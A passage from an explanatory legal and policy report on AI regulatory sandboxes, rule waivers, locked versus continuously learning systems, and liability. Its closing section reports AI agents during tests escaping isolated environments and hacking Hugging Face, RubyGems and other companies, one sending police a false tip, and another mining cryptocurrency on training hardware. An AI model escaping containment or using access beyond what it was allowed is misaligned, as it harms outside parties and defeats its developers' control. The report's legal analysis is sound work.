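The borrowers' legal position is unchanged, but they may have better evidence, because a supervised trial should leave a record of which offers were experiments. They would benefit most if the authority required the lender to find and repay them, since few people will sue for €12.

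### How far an authority can bend the rules

Lawyers and officials disagree about how much freedom the Act gives an authority inside a sandbox. On a narrow reading, the authority can advise a firm and spare it fines, but every legal duty still applies. Article 57(12) supports this reading because it refers to "infringements" during a trial, and a firm cannot infringe a rule that the authority has waived.

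A broader reading relies on the last sentence of Article 57(11). Authorities must stay within the limits of the relevant law, but they are to use their discretion in applying it to a specific project "with the objective of supporting innovation". An official could therefore accept simpler documentation from a five-person start-up, or interpret a vague standard leniently. But the same sentence probably does not let an official suspend a numerical cap on loan charges, which comes from another law and leaves nothing to interpret.

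The EU's wider policy is becoming more flexible. On 4 December 2026, member countries agreed common principles for regulatory sandboxes of every kind. The Brussels Times' *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (2026) reports the Council's view that sandboxes can include temporary exemptions from specific legal requirements. The principles are a recommendation, so they don't amend the AI Act to allow such exemptions. A country that wanted to offer them would still need a law that allowed it.

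Divissenko (2026), in *National Regulatory Sandboxes*, sees the Commission's proposal for those principles as a quiet attempt to simplify regulation from the bottom up. If several trials show that a requirement achieves nothing, regulators will have evidence for removing it. *Testbed Europe* (2026), on the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, is more critical of the same tendency. It describes the AI Act as a space for perpetual experimentation and argues that this makes the law less stable.

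The worry about stability is stronger for exemptions than for relief from fines. When an authority only waives a fine, the rule stays the same for everyone, and a borrower can still rely on it in court. When it lifts the rule, the overcharge may become lawful, and the borrower may have no claim.

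## The view that regulators should suspend rules for trials

Some governments would go further than the EU and waive the rule itself while a firm runs its test. A waiver is a regulator's decision that a rule does not apply to a named participant for a set time. Utah and Texas already have laws that allow waivers for AI, the British government plans to pass such a law, and a US senator has proposed one for federal agencies.

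### Rules that make any trial unlawful

The case for waivers starts with rules that a firm cannot meet, however careful it is. Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology makes this case in *AI Growth Lab* (2025), a call for evidence on a proposed scheme of the same name. The department accepts that much existing law works for AI, but says that some rules are needlessly written for work done by a person, and others for products that never change.

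The clearest example for this view is radiology. British radiation rules require identifiable, registered health professionals to take responsibility for each scan and its interpretation, and an AI system cannot register. A hospital that let an AI system interpret scans alone would break the law even if the system made fewer mistakes than the radiologists. Delivery robots raise a similar problem, because some of the laws on what may use British roads and pavements date from 1835.

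Suppose a rule required a credit officer to approve every loan offer. If the lending agent worked alone, all 10,000 of its offers would break that rule, even if it were programmed to follow the cap on charges. Relief from fines, as in the EU, would not make the offers lawful, and few banks would knowingly make 10,000 unlawful offers.

Rules that assume a fixed product hinder products that learn. *Sen. Ted Cruz proposes federal regulatory sandbox to encourage AI innovation, development*, from the Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, discusses a device that analyses heart images. The device could improve as it received data from more patients, but the approval process holds it back. The think tank argues that a temporary rule for one such product is politically easier to pass than reform for a whole industry.

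It is less clear how often rules are the real obstacle. The British department reports that 60% of businesses responding to an earlier call for evidence saw regulation as a barrier to adopting AI, but firms that answer such calls are not a random sample. In *What the AI Growth Lab gets right*, the Royal Statistical Society argues that the bigger barriers are that firms lack skills and have not prepared their data for AI; a waiver would not help with either problem.

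### Waivers, no-action letters and guidance

A regulator can leave a firm alone without waiving any rules. It can give guidance, explaining how a rule applies while the rule stays in force. In June 2026 Britain announced an advisory version of the Growth Lab for legal services that works this way. Legal requirements stay the same and taking part does not count as approval, according to the UK government's *Advisory AI Growth Lab to support responsible AI adoption in legal services* (2026).

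In a no-action letter, a regulator or its staff tell a firm that they do not intend to take enforcement action over a particular practice. The practice may still be unlawful, so a customer or another agency may be able to sue. A waiver removes the firm's duty to follow the rule, and may also remove the customer's claim.

The American lending company Upstart found that a no-action letter can be a poor fit for a model that changes. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, gave Upstart a letter in 2017 covering its use of machine learning to assess borrowers, and another in 2020. In 2022 Upstart wanted to add many new variables to its model. The Bureau needed time to review them, so Upstart asked it to end the letter early, and the Bureau agreed. A lender whose agent retrained every five hours would have to choose between waiting for review and giving up its letter several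 times a day, unless the letter covered the method of updating instead of a particular version. The same would be true of a waiver.

### Utah and Texas

In Utah, a firm signs a "regulatory mitigation agreement" with the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and the head of the agency whose rule would hinder the trial. The agreement may lift or modify a rule, reduce fines, or give the firm a cure period, which is time to correct a violation before any penalty.

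In December 2024, the office signed an early agreement with ElizaChat, which was developing a mental wellness app for teenagers. The app might end up in conversations for which Utah requires a therapist's licence, and the agreement gave ElizaChat 30 days to correct such cases, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Mitigation Agreement with ElizaChat*. Under a later agreement, an AI system renews prescriptions.

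Cure periods suit learned behaviour better than random exploration. A firm may be unable to predict a bad habit its agent learns, but it can correct the habit once someone notices. With random exploration, the lending agent's owner could refund the 20 overcharged customers within 30 days and then overcharge another 20 the next month, so the agreement would also have to require the owner to fix the cause.

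The Utah Legislature's *Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy Amendments* (2026) took effect on 6 May 2026. An agreement now lasts up to 12 months, and the office can extend it twice by 12 months each time, for a maximum of three years, up from two. The law does not list any rules that officials can never waive, but every requirement that an agreement does not expressly waive, modify or clarify still applies. A firm must show that it has enough money to meet its obligations during the test, and the office can end the agreement at any time for any reason. The amendments also removed a reference to when a firm might have to pay restitution to users, though an agreement can still require restitution if officials decide to include it.

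Utah also added "joint interpretation agreements", in which the firm, the office and the agency agree in writing how an existing law applies to the firm's system. They have the same time limits as waivers but are otherwise closer to formal guidance.

The Texas scheme has been in force since 1 January 2026. Under the Texas Legislature's *Business and Commerce Code* (2025), a firm can test and deploy its system for up to 36 months without the usual licence. It first needs approval from the state's Department of Information Resources and from any agency that would normally regulate it. The department can extend the test for "good cause", and the law sets no limit on extensions. The scheme expressly covers training as well as testing, so it suits an agent that is still learning.

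During the test, the Texas attorney general cannot bring charges over a waived law, and state agencies cannot impose fines or take away licences over it. The law allowing the test does not mention local district attorneys, who bring most criminal cases in the state, but they would struggle to prosecute someone for breaking a waived law.

Officials can never waive certain rules in the state's 2025 AI law, including bans on developing or deploying AI systems with the intent to encourage suicide or crime, or to unlawfully discriminate against protected groups. These rules do not include a cap on loan charges.

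### The SANDBOX Act

Senator Ted Cruz introduced the *SANDBOX Act* in the U.S. Congress on 10 September 2025. LegisLetter's tracking page, *S. 2750*, lists the bill's referral to the Senate Commerce Committee that day as the latest action. Like the AI LEAD Act, the bill will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

The bill would let firms ask the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy for relief from federal agencies' rules. Laws that Congress itself passed are outside its scope. The process would work as follows:

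1. The Office's director sends the request to each agency whose rules it affects.
2. The agency has 90 days to weigh the benefits against the risks, and can ask for 30 more. If it does not reply in time, the director presumes that it has no objection.
3. If the agency refuses, the firm can appeal to the director, who can approve the request anyway.
4. The firm signs an agreement that lists the waived rules and its precautions. It must report any harmful incident within 72 hours.

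A waiver would last two years, and the firm could renew it four times, for a total of ten years. The director would have to agree to each renewal unless circumstances had materially changed or the firm had broken its agreement and not corrected the breach.

The law firm Steptoe calls this a government-wide "enforcement discretion program" in *A proposed framework for enforcement discretion could significantly advance deployment of AI*. That description would also fit a system of no-action letters, but the bill goes further by letting agencies modify their rules and letting firms operate without a licence. Still, most of the protection it spells out is from enforcement. Consumers would keep any existing right to sue for actual damages or for a court order.

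Agencies would have to consider any "risk of economic damage", which the bill defines as tangible, physical harm to a consumer's property or assets. An overcharge of a few dollars by the lending agent is not physical harm, so the agency could consider it only as a possible unfair or deceptive practice.

### Britain and South Korea

Britain's AI Growth Lab cannot waive any rules yet. It first needs an Act of Parliament, as Lord Holmes of Richmond pointed out in a March 2026 debate (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The government plans to get the powers through its Regulating for Growth Bill. In September, HM Treasury promised in *Chancellor takes axe to delays holding back growth* (2026) that the powers would be "ready to deploy next year".

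Under the plan, ministers would make regulations for each sandbox, and a licence would set out each firm's safeguards. Either a central body or the sector's regulator would supervise the trial. *Taming Leviathan* (Kingman and Vadera, 2026) favours a central Innovation Office with powers across all sectors. According to the UK government's guide for businesses, *Regulatory sandboxes* (2026), trials would have time limits, and ministers could seek to make a successful change permanent.

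The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology intends to set "red lines" against waiving consumer protections, safety provisions, fundamental rights, workers' protections and intellectual property rights. Customers' rights to redress would also stay the same. On these terms the Lab could probably lift a rule that a credit officer must approve each loan, but not the cap on charges. This division seems sensible, because the first rule concerns who does the work and the second concerns what happens to the customer. But many rules concern both. The requirement for a registered radiologist is also a safety provision, so a strict red line would block the department's own main example.

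South Korea's Special Act on Support for Financial Innovation, in force since April 2019, allows the Financial Services Commission to exempt a named service from specified financial rules for up to two years, and to extend the exemption by up to two more. The commission cannot grant an exemption if it expects irreparable harm to customers' property or personal information, or serious disruption to financial markets.

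The Korean Act does require insurance, although a firm that cannot get cover can agree with the Commission on another way to pay compensation. The firm must compensate customers for losses the service causes unless it proves that it did not act carelessly or deliberately. Korea's sandbox laws for information technology and industrial products have similar rules.

This rule on proof could help the borrowers in the lending example more than an ordinary right to sue, because they would not need to find out how the agent worked. The lender would have to explain why it had let the agent explore without a limit that a short piece of code could have imposed.

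| Scheme | Underlying duty | Fines | Private lawsuits | Criminal law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utah | Changes only as the agreement provides | Reduced, or delayed by a cure period | Not addressed | Applies, except for anything the agreement waives |
| Texas | Waived or suspended during the test | None for waived rules | Not addressed | The attorney general cannot bring charges over waived laws |
| SANDBOX Act (bill) | Agency rules waived or modified; Acts of Congress still apply | None for waived rules if the firm keeps its agreement | Consumers keep existing claims for actual damages | No enforcement of waived rules; other offences unaffected |
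| UK AI Growth Lab (proposal) | Modified or lifted, outside the red lines | Normal for every rule left in place | Consumer redress unaffected | Depends on the legislation |
| South Korea (finance) | Specified financial rules do not apply | None for those rules | Firm must disprove fault and carry insurance | Applies, except for the lifted rules |

### Competition between regulators

Critics worry that waivers, like the EU's sandboxes, will draw firms to the most lenient regulator, and that regulators will lower their standards to attract them. Governments do see themselves as competing. Pinsent Masons reports that in May 2026 the British government justified its plans by saying that the United States, China, Singapore and Canada were accelerating their own market pilots. Utah's new three-year maximum matches the initial period in Texas, though this may be a coincidence.

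American lawyers have already had this argument about company law. In *Federalism and Corporate Law* (1974), William Cary argued that Delaware attracted companies by weakening protections for shareholders. Ralph Winter replied in 1977 that investors would pay less for shares in badly governed companies, which would push companies towards better law. Winter's reply does not apply well to AI trials, because investors can look up where a company is incorporated before they buy, but few borrowers will check whether a lender has a waiver.

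States that compete for firms by offering waivers have less to offer than states that compete through company law. Delaware's rules on shareholders apply to a company wherever it does business, but a Utah waiver covers only Utah law, so a lenient state can offer a firm little beyond access to its own residents. Competition can also be useful if regulators compete on how quickly and clearly they answer.

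The federal bill would create a different problem. If an agency refused to suspend a rule, a firm could appeal to an office whose programme exists to promote AI, so it would not need to look for a lenient regulator.

### People who did not agree to the risk

A waiver benefits the firm that asks for it but puts some of the risk on people who had no say. Consumer groups have made this a central complaint about the federal bill. *Letter opposing S.2750*, which the National Consumer Law Center joined, objects to waivers of up to a decade for experiments with AI.

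Supporters answer that the public would keep its protections. In *Sen. Cruz Unveils AI Policy Framework to Strengthen American AI Leadership*, the Senate Commerce Committee points to the bill's safeguards against fraud and risks to health and public safety. Firms would also have to disclose on a public website that the product was a test and might not work as intended. This is much weaker than the consent the EU requires for real-world tests outside a sandbox, because a borrower or a pedestrian in a delivery robot's path might never visit the page. The Texas sandbox law does not require firms to tell consumers anything.

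A waiver can also weaken customers' claims, even when they are promised that they can still sue. American courts often treat breaking a safety law as negligence in itself. If a regulator has waived the law, there may be no breach, and the injured person has to prove negligence some other way. Waiving the cap on loan charges could leave the 20 borrowers with no claim at all, unless the regulator made refunds a condition of the waiver.

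The Center for American Progress' *The SANDBOX Act Uses AI Policy as a Trojan Horse* calls the bill a mechanism for broad federal deregulation, and two provisions support this reading. The director could apply for a waiver without a request from any firm, and any firm could then apply to use it. The director would also send Congress a yearly list of rules to repeal or amend, which Congress could consider under a fast-track procedure. Supporters can fairly reply that Congress would still have to vote, and that evidence from trials is a better basis for repealing a rule than lobbying. But that second argument is weaker if a firm has operated without a rule for ten years, because an exemption that long is hardly a trial.

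### A waiver stops at the border

A waiver binds only the government that grants it. The Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 149*, the state's AI law, applies to anyone who "produces a product or service used by residents of this state". A lender with a Utah waiver therefore has to obey Texas law once a Texan borrows from it, and neither state can waive federal law.

The federal bill would not solve this problem either, because it covers only federal agencies' rules. It would let firms apply jointly for federal and state relief, but each state could still refuse. Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz Unveils SANDBOX Act to Ease Federal AI Rules* reports that Cruz and the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, ultimately wanted to stop states from imposing conflicting rules.

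A lender can fairly easily keep its agent within the state that granted the waiver by checking each applicant's address before the agent makes an offer. A coding agent is harder to confine because it may not know the location of a computer it connects to. If it entered a machine in another state without permission, the waiver would be no defence there.

### After the waiver ends

An agent keeps what it learned under a waiver even after the waiver expires. If a regulator lifted the cap for a year, the lending agent could learn that overpriced loans are profitable, and it would still prefer them when the cap returned.

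The SANDBOX Act would make applicants confirm that they understand they must obey every rule once the trial ends. A lender could comply by testing a programmed cap before the waiver expired, or by restoring the version of the agent it saved before the trial. Restoring the old version would erase everything else the agent had learned during the trial, so a lender that expected the cap to return would do better to leave it in the software throughout.

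## The view that an agent should not learn in live use at all

A lender could avoid having to make an agent forget what customers taught it by never letting it learn from them. On this view, developers should train an agent in simulation or on past records, test it, and release it as a locked system, meaning one whose behaviour does not change through use. They would make any improvement in a new version and test it before anyone relied on it.

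### Testing the version people use

The practical argument for locking is that test results stay valid for longer. Suppose each of the lending agent's offers has the same small chance, *p*, of being unlawful. The chance that *n* test offers all turn out to be lawful is

$$(1-p)^n$$

If *p* is 0.1%, 3,000 test offers in a row will all be lawful only about 5% of the time. A lender that tests 3,000 offers and finds no violations can be fairly confident that the true rate is below 0.1%, at least while the agent and its customers stay the same. If the agent retrained every five hours, as Cursor's does, the lender would have about 1,750 new versions a year. Checking each one as thoroughly would take more than five million test offers a year.

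*FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications* describes the same worry in medicine, where an algorithm that keeps learning could drift from the version the regulator reviewed. Just Tech's *Impact Assessment of Human-Algorithm Feedback Loops* goes further and argues that nobody can test adaptive algorithms for bias. This claim is too strong because a firm can test any single version, though the result may soon be out of date.

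Locking also weakens Matthias's argument that nobody is to blame for what a learning machine does, since the argument depends on the machine changing after its maker releases it. But a locked agent can still break the law. If the lending agent offered unlawful terms about 5% of the time at the end of training, that rate would never improve. The pricing programs that learned to collude did so in simulation, so a firm could lock them and still overcharge its customers. Locking only makes such behavior easier to find before release.

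### Customers as experimental subjects

There is also a moral argument about consent. *Exploring or Exploiting?* (Bird, Barocas and colleagues, 2016) discusses "autonomous experimentation", in which software runs experiments on users by itself. The paper treats the ethical questions as urgent because these systems were reaching services that large populations depend on, such as transport and health care. It applies three principles from medical research: respect for persons (protecting users' autonomy), beneficence (minimising the risk to them) and justice (distributing the risk fairly).

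The exploring lender does badly on the first two. Its borrowers do not know that their price is an experiment, so they cannot refuse to take part, and the lender could have blocked unlawful charges in advance. Whether it satisfies the third depends on who receives the experimental offers. Choosing customers at random may not make the experiment fair. *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning* (2018) cites research showing that the burden of exploration can fall unfairly on one group. That burden can grow when the system learns from that group and the majority together, even though the extra data speeds up learning overall.

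*Workshop on the Ethics of Online Experimentation* (2016) rejects the distinction a firm might draw between improving a product and studying people. It argues that even tests meant only to improve a technical system are increasingly experiments on humans, because they systematically vary what users experience.

The best reply is that locking a system may also impose an untested choice on everyone. The Petrie-Flom Center (2015), a health law centre at Harvard, published a defence of some experiments without consent. It describes an "A/B illusion", in which people see the risk in comparing option A with option B but overlook the risk when someone powerful picks A on a hunch. *A Smoothed Analysis of the Greedy Algorithm* (2018) acknowledges that harming someone today for the sake of hypothetical people later can be repugnant, but adds that too little exploration can cause a catastrophic failure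 to learn, which can also be unfair. For instance, a lender that never lends in a certain neighbourhood will never find out whether people there would have repaid.

This reply works when nobody knows which of two lawful options is better. It does not justify testing terms that the law already forbids, and in many cases the firm could ask people first.

### Approving future changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has tried to keep the benefits of locking without preventing improvement. In December 2024, when the FDA issued its main guidance on the subject, Healthcare Dive reported that the AI devices on the market were locked. Makers generally had to file a new application for each significant change.

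A predetermined change control plan lets the maker get a set of future changes approved together with the device. Congress put these plans into law in December 2022. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), which the FDA reissued in August 2025, recommends three parts:

1. The description of modifications lists each planned change and how often the maker expects to update the device. It also states whether every device will change in the same way, and whether people or software will make the change.
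2. The modification protocol sets out how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test it against criteria chosen beforehand, release the update and inform users.
3. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the tests will control the risks.

The changes must keep the device within its intended use. The FDA will consider plans in which software updates the model automatically, which it calls "continuous learning", but suggests that makers set firm limits on such updates and discuss them with the agency early.

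One device with a plan is Fibresolve, which analyses chest scans to help doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. The FDA cleared it with its plan on 7 November 2025, according to the agency's *510(k) Premarket Notification* (2025). The FDA summary reproduced in Innolitics' *Fibresolve (with PCCP)* (2025) lists three kinds of change that the plan allows: a new model architecture, new training data, and extra inputs such as the patient's age. Each new version must perform no worse than the one before, within a set margin.

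*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of Fibresolve made under the plan. Some of the researchers work for Imvaria, which makes Fibresolve. The new version also uses the patient's age, sex and a measure of lung capacity. In a test on 300 patients, it identified 37 of the 83 who had the disease, compared with 34 for the old version, and raised three fewer false alarms among the other 217. Differences this small could be due to chance, but the test only had to show that the new version was not worse by 10 percentage points or more.

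A margin like that could be dangerous if a maker compared each version only with the last. Three updates could then lower the share of healthy results the device gets right from 87% to 57% without any of them breaching the margin. Fibresolve's protocol guards against this by also requiring every version to meet the original minimum standards. An agent that retrains every few hours would need the same protection, because it could use up its margin in a day.

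Fibresolve's maker retrains it outside live use and releases each update as a new locked version, so it does not learn by trying things on patients. The plan therefore mostly makes locking more convenient.

Few devices have such plans, though published counts differ. Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports 43 among 794 AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4%. But *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found 28 among 168 devices authorised in 2024, and *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* found 22 among radiology devices cleared in 2025. Those two counts add up to 50, more than the 43 reported for the whole period. Inconsistent records may partly explain the difference. For 9 of the 34 radiology AI devices with plans,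 the FDA's database did not match the device's own summary. The public summaries also did not cover continuous monitoring or how far performance could slip before the maker had to retrain.

### Trading algorithms and the AI Act

EU rules on algorithmic trading rely more on the firm's own controls. Under Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589, which has applied since January 2018, an investment firm must test an algorithm before deploying or substantially updating it. The firm must do much of this testing in an environment separate from live trading, to check that the algorithm does not behave in unintended ways or contribute to disorderly markets. A person designated by senior management must then authorise the release. No regulator has to approve the algorithm first, and a firm that buys its software from a supplier is still fully responsible for complying with the rules.

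The firm must also control deployment by setting limits beforehand on how many financial instruments the algorithm trades, the price, value and number of its orders, the positions it can build up, and how many trading venues it uses. The firm must be able to cancel all its outstanding orders immediately.

The lender could apply this idea by allowing its exploring agent only 500 offers in the first week. It would then expect two or three unlawful offers instead of 50, and could stop the agent before it made more. The trading rules do not ban learning in live markets, but they make it awkward, because the firm has to decide when learned behaviour counts as a substantial update that needs new tests and authorisation.

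The EU AI Act likewise permits high-risk systems to keep learning after release. Article 15(4) requires their developers to remove or reduce, as far as possible, the risk of feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence the data it uses later. For example, if policing software sends more officers to one district, they will record more crime there, and those records will lead the software to send even more officers.

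Locking a system does not necessarily end the feedback loop. If a developer replaces the locked version every year and trains each new version on records the previous one helped create, the same result may develop more slowly. It is unclear whether such a system "continues to learn" in the sense of Article 15(4).

Article 43(4) of the AI Act requires a new conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the Act's requirements, after a substantial modification. Its exception for learning that the provider planned and documented resembles the FDA's arrangement. However, the FDA reviews a maker's plan, while under the AI Act the provider of a credit-scoring system carries out the conformity assessment itself, so it can write and approve its own plan. An authority may challenge the plan later, but by then the agent may have been learning from borrowers for months.

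### Who answers for a planned change

An American device maker that follows its plan needs no further permission, so the FDA cannot penalise it merely for making the change. Patients can often still sue. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the US Supreme Court allowed claims over a device that reached the market by the route Fibresolve used for its latest clearance, in which the FDA mainly checks that a device is equivalent to one already on sale. Following the plan would help the maker show that it took care, but would not be a complete defence.

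The riskiest devices go through a stricter review. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that approval under this review bars state-law claims that would require more of the maker than the FDA did. A patient harmed by a planned change might then have no claim, even though the change went exactly as the maker and the regulator intended. Approval in advance can therefore leave a victim worse off than the EU's sandboxes do, because the sandboxes preserve claims for damages.

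A maker can leave its plan without meaning to. In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, a company retrains a hospital monitor that detects when a patient becomes unstable, and the new version turns out to predict instability as well. If the company wants to advertise this, it needs a new application, because the plan did not cover prediction. In another example, a company changes software that recommends ventilator settings. The plan lists the change, but the company has to judge the results against a different reference standard, which also takes the change outside the plan.

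Departing from the plan generally makes the device "adulterated and misbranded" under federal law, so the FDA can have it seized or ask a court to stop its sale. Selling such a device is also a crime, and prosecutors can obtain a misdemeanour conviction without proving intent. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president, who had been fined $250 over rodents in a food warehouse, because he had the authority to prevent or correct the problem.

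This avoids much of the difficulty with offences that depend on intent, because releasing the unauthorised version is itself the offence.

In the EU, a provider whose system changes within the plan need not repeat its assessment, but it can still be liable for any damage. A change outside the plan may require a new assessment. If a lender made that change through its own retraining of a supplier's agent, the lender would probably be responsible if nobody did the assessment. In either case, the overcharged borrowers could hold the lender responsible because it made the loans.

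### What tests miss and how systems age

Locking depends on tests that resemble real use, and often they don't. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues report that the first version of Fibresolve detected 67% of cases in the data its developers used for validation, but only 41% in the later test on 300 patients. Part of the difference may be because the later set included lower-quality scans, on which the device did worse. The FDA's *De Novo Summary (DEN220040)* warns that the later test's results might not hold for more modern equipment, because the scans dated from 2005 to 2018.

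Simulated customers are less reliable still, because they respond only in ways their programmer thought of. A firm can narrow the gap by running a new version alongside the old one on live cases without acting on the new version's decisions. This works well for scans, since doctors can compare both versions' answers with the eventual diagnosis, but less well for loans, because nobody can observe how a borrower would have responded to an offer the lender never made.

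Conditions also change after testing ends. In April 2020, the University of Michigan's hospital switched off a widely used sepsis alarm because the pandemic had changed its patients. The link between fever and sepsis no longer matched the training data, and the algorithm had not changed with it. The lending agent could likewise start breaking the law after a rule change. If Britain cut its daily cap from 0.8% to 0.7%, the most a lender could charge on £200 over 30 days would fall from £48 to £42, and an agent locked under the old cap would go on offering loans with a £48 charge.

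A sensible version of this view requires monitoring. Draft FDA guidance from 2025 covers plans to detect drift in the data once a device is in use, according to *From Bench to Bedside*. The EU's new Product Liability Directive goes further and makes manufacturers liable for defects in software they still control if those defects are caused by a lack of updates needed to keep the product safe. A firm that stops its system from learning and then fails to maintain it may therefore be as exposed to liability as one that lets its system learn badly.

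### Agents with memory

Locking is hard to define for many AI agents, because the notes they save can change their behaviour while their weights stay fixed. Even an agent without a memory can change its behaviour if it reads web pages that change or if its supplier replaces the underlying model.

Regulators' definitions differ in whether they seem to cover saved notes. The FDA's guidance describes continuous learning as automatic modification of the AI model, which, read literally, leaves them out. But the agency generally requires a new application when a change to the device could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness, and a note could easily do that. The European Commission's February 2025 guidelines on what counts as an AI system describe an adaptive system as one whose behaviour can change while in use, so that the same input may produce a different result. A lending agent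 that charges more because of a saved note would fit that description.

Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, a voluntary code from January 2026, lists memory as a component of an agent, separate from the model. But none of these documents settles when a new note in memory would need fresh approval.

The case against learning in live use depends largely on whether a lesson from one customer affects another. An agent that remembers a borrower's address, or that she prefers to repay on Fridays, is like a clerk keeping a file. An agent that notes which kinds of people tolerate higher prices is experimenting on some customers and using the results on others, which supporters of locking want to prevent. A lender could allow the first kind of memory and block the second by keeping each customer's notes separate and requiring any shared note to be tested as an update before release.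 It would also have to keep its supplier's model at the same version, or the agent could change without the lender doing anything.

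## Does existing law reach a model that is still being tested?

The most serious violations that AI developers disclosed in 2026 happened during their own tests, so locking an agent at release would not have prevented them. In the best-known case, OpenAI models broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and test materials and had no part in the test.

### Tests that reached other people's computers

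*OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out of a secure test* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026) describes a test of how well two OpenAI models could hack. The company had removed the safeguards that might normally have held the models back. To find the answers, the models left a test environment that should have had no internet access and took them from Hugging Face's systems. One of the models, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already available to the public. OpenAI had not released the other, which was more powerful.

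Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an AI agent had attacked it, but did not know whose agent it was. OpenAI announced on 21 July that its own models had carried out the attack. According to Kahn and Forlini, OpenAI detected the attack itself, but Hugging Face had already contained it by the time OpenAI got in touch. California's attorney general later said that OpenAI learned of the attack from Hugging Face days afterwards. The difference matters because a developer that was not watching its own test will struggle to show that it took care.

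Other developers then disclosed their own incidents. The International Bar Association's *Artificial intelligence* reports that Anthropic and Meta mistakenly gave agents internet access during tests, and that the agents hacked other companies. Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, describes a similar disclosure by Google. Further cases appear in the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), a lawsuit against five AI developers.

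| Developer | Outside party | How the public found out |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | RubyGems, a public library of software, in May | Reports after the Hugging Face incident |
| OpenAI | Hugging Face, in July | Hugging Face on 16 July, then OpenAI on 21 July |
| Anthropic | Other companies | Anthropic, after OpenAI's announcement |
| Meta | Other companies | Meta, after OpenAI's announcement |
| Google | Three companies | Google, on 18 September |
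| OpenAI | An Australian government health database | Press reports on 23 September |
| Anthropic | Philadelphia police, who received a false tip about an unsolved murder | Anthropic, by 9 October |

The July incident happened during an evaluation. Kahn and Forlini do not mention either OpenAI model being retrained during it, so the agents were probably not learning in the strict sense. The Anthropic, Meta and Google incidents also happened during tests.

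The clearest documented violation during reinforcement learning itself is still that of ROME, a coding agent that an Alibaba-affiliated team caught mining cryptocurrency on its training hardware. The hardware probably belonged to the developers or their employer, and if so, outsiders had little to sue over. Legally, who owned the computers the agents misused mattered more than whether the agents were still learning.

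### The first lawsuit over Hugging Face

On 29 September, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a New York nonprofit, sued OpenAI and its foundation in San Francisco Superior Court. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*, cites a report that this appears to be the first public case seeking to hold an AI developer liable for harm done by its rogue systems.

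LASST had to combine two California laws to sue OpenAI. The Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act, section 502 of the Penal Code, forbids knowingly entering a computer without permission or causing such entry. LASST alleges that OpenAI did this to Hugging Face, took data and introduced harmful code. But only the owner or lessee of the computers or data can sue for compensation under section 502. LASST therefore sued under the Unfair Competition Law, which lets a plaintiff challenge a business practice because it is unfair or breaks another law.

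A private plaintiff under the Unfair Competition Law must itself have lost money or property. To show such a loss, LASST relies on dozens of hours that its staff diverted from other projects to brief regulators, civil society groups and the public about the incident, according to *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) on the news site Bot Mutiny.

The California Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), where the association's staff had spent about 200 hours responding to an insurer's policy. Time spent preparing the lawsuit does not count. OpenAI can reply that an AI safety group explains AI incidents to officials anyway.

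LASST does not ask for damages, which private plaintiffs cannot recover under the Unfair Competition Law. It asks for its legal fees and for an order forbidding OpenAI to knowingly enter computers without authorisation, either itself or through its agents. The word "knowingly" could cause trouble later. If it refers only to what OpenAI's employees know, another accidental escape would not breach the order. If it also covers what an agent can work out for itself, almost any escape might breach it.

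LASST also relies on California Civil Code section 1714.46, which bars defendants from blaming the AI. That section applies when someone alleges that AI harmed the plaintiff, so OpenAI may argue that the harm fell on Hugging Face, not LASST. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". News reports describe no steps in the case after the filing.

Hugging Face would be a much stronger plaintiff. LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, says his group went ahead because Hugging Face was not acting, for what he called "structural reasons". Hugging Face's chief executive publicly thanked OpenAI for its collaboration, and OpenAI gave the company access to a less restricted version of GPT-5.6 Sol to help it defend itself. Hugging Face can still sue, and generally has three years to do so under section 502 and two under the federal hacking law.

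### What hacking laws require someone to know

Under the most widely used provision of the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the offender must intentionally enter a computer without authorisation, or go beyond the access they have, and obtain information. Other provisions cover damage caused recklessly or even by accident, but only if the entry was intentional. A victim can also sue under the Act, usually after losing at least $5,000, but has to prove the same violation.

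It is hard to say who had that intent in July. OpenAI's staff intended to run a hacking test in an isolated environment, and no published evidence shows that any of them meant the agents to enter Hugging Face. The Act also rules out lawsuits over negligent software design, which blocks the most natural complaint against OpenAI, that it built and contained its agents carelessly.

The agents themselves came closer to having a purpose. LASST cites an independent report by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, which found that some agents had described their actions as "out of scope and unethical". But the Act punishes people and companies, so a court would first have to attribute the agents' apparent intentions to OpenAI, as some scholars discussed earlier propose.

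A court that looked only at a model's reasoning could reach odd results. According to Soares, Google's model guessed login details that it took to be within the scope of its test. The court might treat this as an honest mistake, although three companies had suffered an intrusion.

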